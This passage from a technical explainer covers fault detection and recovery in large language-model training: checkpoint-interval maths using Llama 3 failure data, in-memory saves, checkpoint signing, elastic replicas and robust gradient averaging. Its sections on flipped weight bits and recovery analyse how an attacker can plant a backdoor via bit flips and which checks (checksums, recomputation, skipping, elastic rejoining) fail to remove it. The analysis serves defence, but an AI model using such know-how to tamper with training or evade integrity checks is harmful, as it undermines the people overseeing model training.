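| SDCHunter | Differences between copies of the model | Within an hour or so of a visible symptom | Under 0.01% normally, about 4% during replay | 40 defective GPUs |
| ByteRobust | Faults that recur in tests or replay | 71 minutes on average after a NaN | Job stops during the search | Replay needed for 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs |

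The evidence is strongest for AEGIS in finding faults that cause no symptoms, and for SDCHunter in tracing a fault once engineers suspect one. They work well together, and ByteDance uses both.

### Flipped bits in stored weights

An attacker who flips a bit in a stored weight leaves the GPU's arithmetic intact. In the matrix example, suppose a flip changes the 5 in B to 13. The GPU correctly multiplies A by the altered matrix, and the rows of the product add up to 49 and 117. The altered rows of B add up to 19 and 15, so the expected sums are

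1 × 19 + 2 × 15 = 49 and 3 × 19 + 4 × 15 = 117

The checksum passes despite a bit flip in a weight because both sides of the check use the same wrong value. Repeating the calculation reveals the error only if the flip happens between the two runs.

| What the attacker changes | Matrix checksum | Recomputation on the same GPU | Comparing copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weight, before the forward pass | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the comparison comes before the next update |
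| Working weight, between the forward pass and recomputation | Misses it | Can detect it | Detects it if the comparison comes before the next update |
| Master weight that other GPUs also hold | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Master weight with no other copy | Misses it | Misses it | Has nothing to compare |
| Calculation in the forward pass | Can detect it | Detects it unless the attacker repeats the fault | Misses it once the GPUs have averaged their gradients |

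The last row covers attacks such as FooBaR, which skips instructions during training. Computation checks are more useful against these attacks, because the attacker would have to cause the same fault twice to avoid detection.

The update-size detector would probably miss a carefully chosen weight flip, because the flip doesn't directly change the gradient or the optimizer's averages, and a backdoor has little effect on normal examples. SDCHunter would normally miss it too. Both halves of the job load the same checkpoint, so they get the same results if it already contains the altered weight, and an older checkpoint gives both halves correct weights, so their results differ only if the attacker flips a weight again.

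Altenbernd and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani that fits this threat better. If training is deterministic, GPUs that hold the same weights and optimizer state can regularly compare checksums of both. A bit flip on one GPU makes its checksum differ from the others, however small the change. Fully sharded training would need a second copy of each slice, or the per-update checksums described earlier.

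Replaying part of the run on other machines also works without a second copy. The machines start from a saved checkpoint, repeat the steps up to the next one, and compare their final weights with the saved ones. The weights will differ if a bit flipped in the original run during that interval and the change lasted until the end of it. A flip from before the starting checkpoint would be in both runs and go unnoticed. Replaying a random tenth of the intervals would add about a tenth to the computation needed for training and catch a single lasting flip one time in ten. An attack like DeepVenom, which adds flips in several rounds, would be easier to catch. If it changed weights in seven different intervals, the chance of replaying at least one of them would be about half.

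## Recovering from faults with checkpoints and restarts

When a fault stops a run, or engineers find that a GPU has been computing wrong results, they normally remove the faulty machine and restart from a checkpoint. The run then repeats the work it did after saving that checkpoint. On the largest clusters this happens several times a day.

### The Llama 3 record

The most commonly cited example comes from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta was training a model with 405 billion weights on up to 16,384 GPUs, and the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

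| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| HBM3 memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other GPU parts | 42 | 10.0% |
| SDC | 6 | 1.4% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7.2% |

The first four rows, all GPU problems, add up to 64 percent. The paper gives 58.7 percent because it lists 148 out of 419 as 30.1 percent, which is apparently a misprint. The run needed significant intervention from engineers only three times and spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

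The mix of causes has since changed. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. HBM was the leading cause of interruptions, at 22.9 percent, while faulty GPU computation had fallen to 7.4 percent after Meta began isolating faulty GPUs more aggressively. SDC and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 percent, and engineers traced all of them to seven machines. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs per Llama 3 server.

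The same team expects a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Scaling up the failure rate from its 32,000-GPU job would give one every 50 minutes, and scaling up the Llama 3 rate would give one every 30 minutes. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the 18-minute figure may be pessimistic.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving often wastes time on saves, and saving rarely wastes work when something fails. Let δ be the time training pauses for each save, T the time between saves, and M the mean time between failures. Saves take up a share δ/T of the run. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work, once every M. So

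share of time lost = δ/T + T/(2M)

The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−δ/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives T = √(2δM)

At that interval both costs are equal, and together they come to √(2δ/M). For Llama 3, M is 54 days divided by 419, or about 186 minutes. With a one-minute save:

T = √(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes

share of time lost = √(2 × 1 / 186) ≈ 10.4%

Restarts add another 5.4 percentage points if each takes ten minutes. Since Meta lost less than 10 percent of its training time in total, each save must have paused training for well under a minute.

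| Pause for each save | Best interval | Time lost, without restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 43 minutes | 23% |
| 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10.4% |
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4.2% |
| 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% |
| 0.04 seconds | 30 seconds | 0.3% |

The interval doesn't have to be exact. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies the formula to a Korean cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, where training ended abnormally about every 56 hours and a save took around 18 seconds. For most of the run, it saved every 134 minutes, about three times the best interval of 45 minutes. It lost 2.2 percent of its time to saves and repeated work, and would have lost 1.3 percent at the best interval.

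### Faster saves and slower restarts

Wan and colleagues' system, ByteRobust, shortens the pause for each save by keeping checkpoints in memory. Each GPU copies its part of the training state to host memory and sends a second copy to another machine while the network is idle. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, ByteRobust saved after every step, so a crash would lose about one step of work. Each save paused training for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for Megatron-LM's ordinary save, and saving slowed training by less than 0.9 percent.

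Once saves are this fast, restarts account for most of the lost time. On the Korean cluster, loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average. With a failure every 56 hours, that is 1 percent of the run, but at the Llama 3 failure rate it would be 18 percent. Restarts also take longer on bigger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that just reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, where a full restart took up to ten minutes. If a failure comes every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes, or 44 percent of the time, for training, and some of that is used to repeat lost work.

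*PHOENIX* (2026) describes swapping in a replacement machine without restarting the whole job. On 64 machines, recovery took about 30 seconds. An ordinary restart took 150 seconds, plus the time to repeat the lost steps, which would have been 82 minutes after one simulated failure. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the ordinary run saved only every 2.9 hours. Its saves took 8.9 seconds and it had two failures in 2.4 days, so the formula gives a best interval between saves of about 23 minutes.

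### When the checkpoints are already spoiled

The formula assumes that engineers notice a failure immediately. But silent corruption can go unnoticed for thousands of steps, and every checkpoint saved in the meantime may be corrupted. In-memory copies don't help because they cover only the last step or two.

The operator therefore has to keep old checkpoints for longer than it takes to detect a fault, and the average delay isn't long enough. Suppose a defect becomes visible with probability *p* at each step. The chance that nobody has noticed it after *n* steps is

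(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a defect has probability p of becoming visible at each step, it takes 1/p steps on average to show. Keeping checkpoints for that long leaves a clean copy in only 63 percent of cases. Reaching 95 percent takes 3/p steps, and reaching 99 percent takes 4.6/p. The rarest defect in the estimates by Zheng and colleagues is visible once in 10,000 steps, so a 95 percent chance of having a clean copy requires checkpoints going back 30,000 steps.

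Storing older checkpoints is practical. On the Korean cluster, each checkpoint of a model with 102 billion weights took up about 1.3 TB. Keeping one per 1,000 steps would need about 40 TB, and the cluster had more than 2,000 TB of storage. An operator can also delete some of the older copies, though a restart may then have to go back somewhat further than necessary.

Engineers still have to find the last clean checkpoint. They can replay the intervals between checkpoints, as described earlier for flipped weights, and check several at a time. The earliest interval whose replay doesn't match the original run contains the first error. A binary search could mislead them, because an interval that starts from a corrupted checkpoint may still match.

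Meta warns that restarted runs will eventually fail again if the faulty machine is still in the cluster. In one case that Salpekar and colleagues describe, engineers traced the faulty machine after 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. They worked out which server held those weights and then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Such investigations took between several hours and several days. Meta also saves checkpoints more often while it looks for a faulty machine, to narrow down when the errors began. An operator who keeps a fixed number of checkpoints would then lose the old, clean ones sooner, so deleting checkpoints by age is safer.

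### Hashing and signing checkpoints

Keeping checkpoints for months also gives an attacker more time to alter them. Each machine can store a SHA-256 hash of its own slice of the checkpoint, but an attacker who can change the file may also be able to replace the hash. A digital signature prevents this if its private key is on a separate, well-protected machine. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature before loading the checkpoint.

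The signed record should cover the whole set of slices, the step number and the hash of the previous record. Otherwise an attacker could mix slices from different steps or pass off an old checkpoint as the newest. Restoring an old checkpoint could undo weeks of training, even if the checkpoint itself is valid.

Like a checksum, a signature can't show that the weights were right when the run saved them. The errors a hash can reveal also depend on where the software computes it. If a bit flips while the data waits in host memory to be written to disk, a hash computed earlier on the GPU would reveal the error, but one computed from host memory after the flip would not.

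Runs that hold several full copies of the model can guard against errors better, because the signing machine can be set to sign a checkpoint only if the copies' hashes match. The system that Salpekar and colleagues built writes only one copy to storage. This saves time, but any error in that copy ends up in the checkpoint unless something compares it with the other copies first.

### Repeating, skipping or clipping one step

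Training software can recover from an error without a checkpoint if it detects the error in the step where it occurs and the old weights and optimizer state are still available.

**Repeating the step** works against errors that don't recur. In earlier large runs at Google, finding a machine with SDC could take many hours, and the run then had to go back and redo many possibly corrupt steps. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the software now repeats any suspicious step immediately, which adds about a quarter of a percent to the computation. The update-size detector built by Altenbernd and colleagues also repeats suspicious steps and slows training by about 1 percent. Repeating the step on different hardware is more reliable, because the fault may recur on the same hardware.

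**Skipping the update** throws away one batch of work. A proper skip leaves the weights and both of Adam's running averages unchanged, unlike clipping an infinite gradient. Skipping only helps if the error is obvious. One faulty machine described earlier ruined a run even though the software skipped every step with a NaN. Altenbernd and colleagues also mention a proposal to reset the momentum of any weight whose gradient spikes. Nobody has shown that this works for hardware errors, which could trigger resets across much of the model at once.

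Gradient clipping takes little compute and limits the damage from a huge gradient, but it shrinks the correct values along with the wrong ones. Suppose the gradient norm is normally 2 and the limit is 1, so clipping halves every value. If one wrong number raises the norm to 1,000, clipping divides every value by 1,000. The correct values are then 500 times smaller than usual, and the step is largely wasted. Meta describes another version that limits each number separately and replaces a NaN with the largest or smallest value allowed, so the run continues with an invented number in the gradient.

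### Replacing a machine or continuing without it

Lasting faults tend to be concentrated in a few machines. On the Korean cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine. Removing such a machine prevents many later failures, although it doesn't repair weights that are already wrong.

In 19 large ByteDance jobs, removing a machine after a real-time check solved 32.5 percent of failures, and retrying solved another 22.7 percent. Wan and colleagues' system, ByteRobust, keeps a few tested spare machines running, four for a job on 1,024 machines, so the job can resume about 11 times faster than if it were entirely rescheduled. If ByteRobust can't tell which machine is at fault, it removes a whole group, typically eight machines of which one or two are faulty. The healthy machines in the group sit idle for a while, but this matters little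 in a job that uses 1,200 machines.

Google builds the spare capacity into the network. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) describe racks of 64 chips connected by optical switches, which can route around a failed rack. A system of 9,216 chips can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and have 16 racks, or 11 percent of the hardware, to spare.

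The run can also continue during the repair. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,304 GPUs into 12 replicas, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica drops out. To rejoin, that replica copies the latest weights and optimizer state from one of the others while they compute the next step, and it contributes a gradient of zero for that step. All 12 then apply the same combined gradient and end up with identical weights.

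They calculate that this raises the useful share of time from 44 to 80 percent. In each 18-minute period, all the replicas train for eight minutes, everything stalls for three, and 11 of the 12 train for the remaining seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

However, the three-minute stall seems to assume two software fixes that the team hadn't yet tested at full scale. In the actual test, training stalled for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the replica returned, which gives about 72 percent.

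Smaller replicas would lose less capacity when one fails, but each must be large enough to hold the whole model. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), also from Meta, describes the same approach with groups of about 4,000 GPUs. Google's version loses tens of seconds per interruption, down from ten minutes or more, and keeps about 97 percent of normal speed while the failed part recovers. The Gemini 2.5 run spent 93.4 percent of its time computing.

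While a replica is missing, training uses smaller batches. In tests on 256 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three replicas at a time for as long as 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more but returned to normal. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas still working smoothed out the fluctuations. With 11 of 12 replicas working, this lowers the learning rate by about 4 percent.

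### Averaging that ignores outliers

Elastic training removes a replica that has visibly failed, while robust averaging is meant for one that keeps sending wrong gradients. Suppose five replicas compute gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 256 for the same weight. The ordinary average is 52, but the median is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, gives 1.03. Both methods work as long as most replicas are healthy, and the trimmed mean must drop at least as many values from each end as there are faulty replicas.

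Gradients from healthy workers also differ, because the workers process different examples, and taking the median discards much of the information in those gradients. If the differences follow a bell curve, the median of many values has about 57 percent more variance than their mean, so the batch would have to be about 57 percent larger to give an equally precise gradient. A lightly trimmed mean, which drops only a few of the most extreme values, loses much less precision.

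Taking a median also makes communication harder, because it requires all the separate values in one place. In ordinary all-reduce, GPUs add up gradients as they pass them along, so each one handles only a running total. Gathering the separate values would be easier with Meta's 12 replicas than with thousands of separate workers. No operator appears to have published measurements of the overhead of robust averaging in a large language-model run.

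### Whether recovery removes a deliberate change

Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor by flipping bits in the master weights, as in the attacks on fine-tuning described earlier.

| Response | Does it remove the altered weight? |
|---|---|
| Repeating the step | No, the repeat starts from the same weight |
| Skipping the update | No, the flip was not part of the update |
| Clipping gradients | No, it doesn't limit the weights |
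| Replacing a machine | Only if no other machine or checkpoint has the altered weight |
| Continuing with fewer replicas | Only if the altered copy is the one that drops out |
| Robust averaging of gradients | No, each replica keeps its own weights |
| Restoring a checkpoint | Yes, if the run saved it before the flip |

Elastic training can even spread the change, because a returning replica copies its weights from one of the others, including any backdoor in them. Comparing hashes across the replicas before the copy would prevent this.

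Attacks that corrupt calculations are somewhat easier to counter. Repeating a step gives a clean result if the attacker doesn't interfere again, and robust averaging discards extreme gradients from a single worker. In federated learning, where the server averages the weights themselves, robust averaging would also discard a large change caused by one bit flip. It might miss the gradual attack by Vuillod and colleagues, because the small changes that attack makes could look like ordinary differences between participants.

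Of the remedies listed, only restoring an old checkpoint dependably fixes an altered weight, but the operator has no reason to do this if a backdoor causes no noticeable problems. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't remove the attacker's program, so an attacker who still has access to the machine could plant the backdoor again after the restart.
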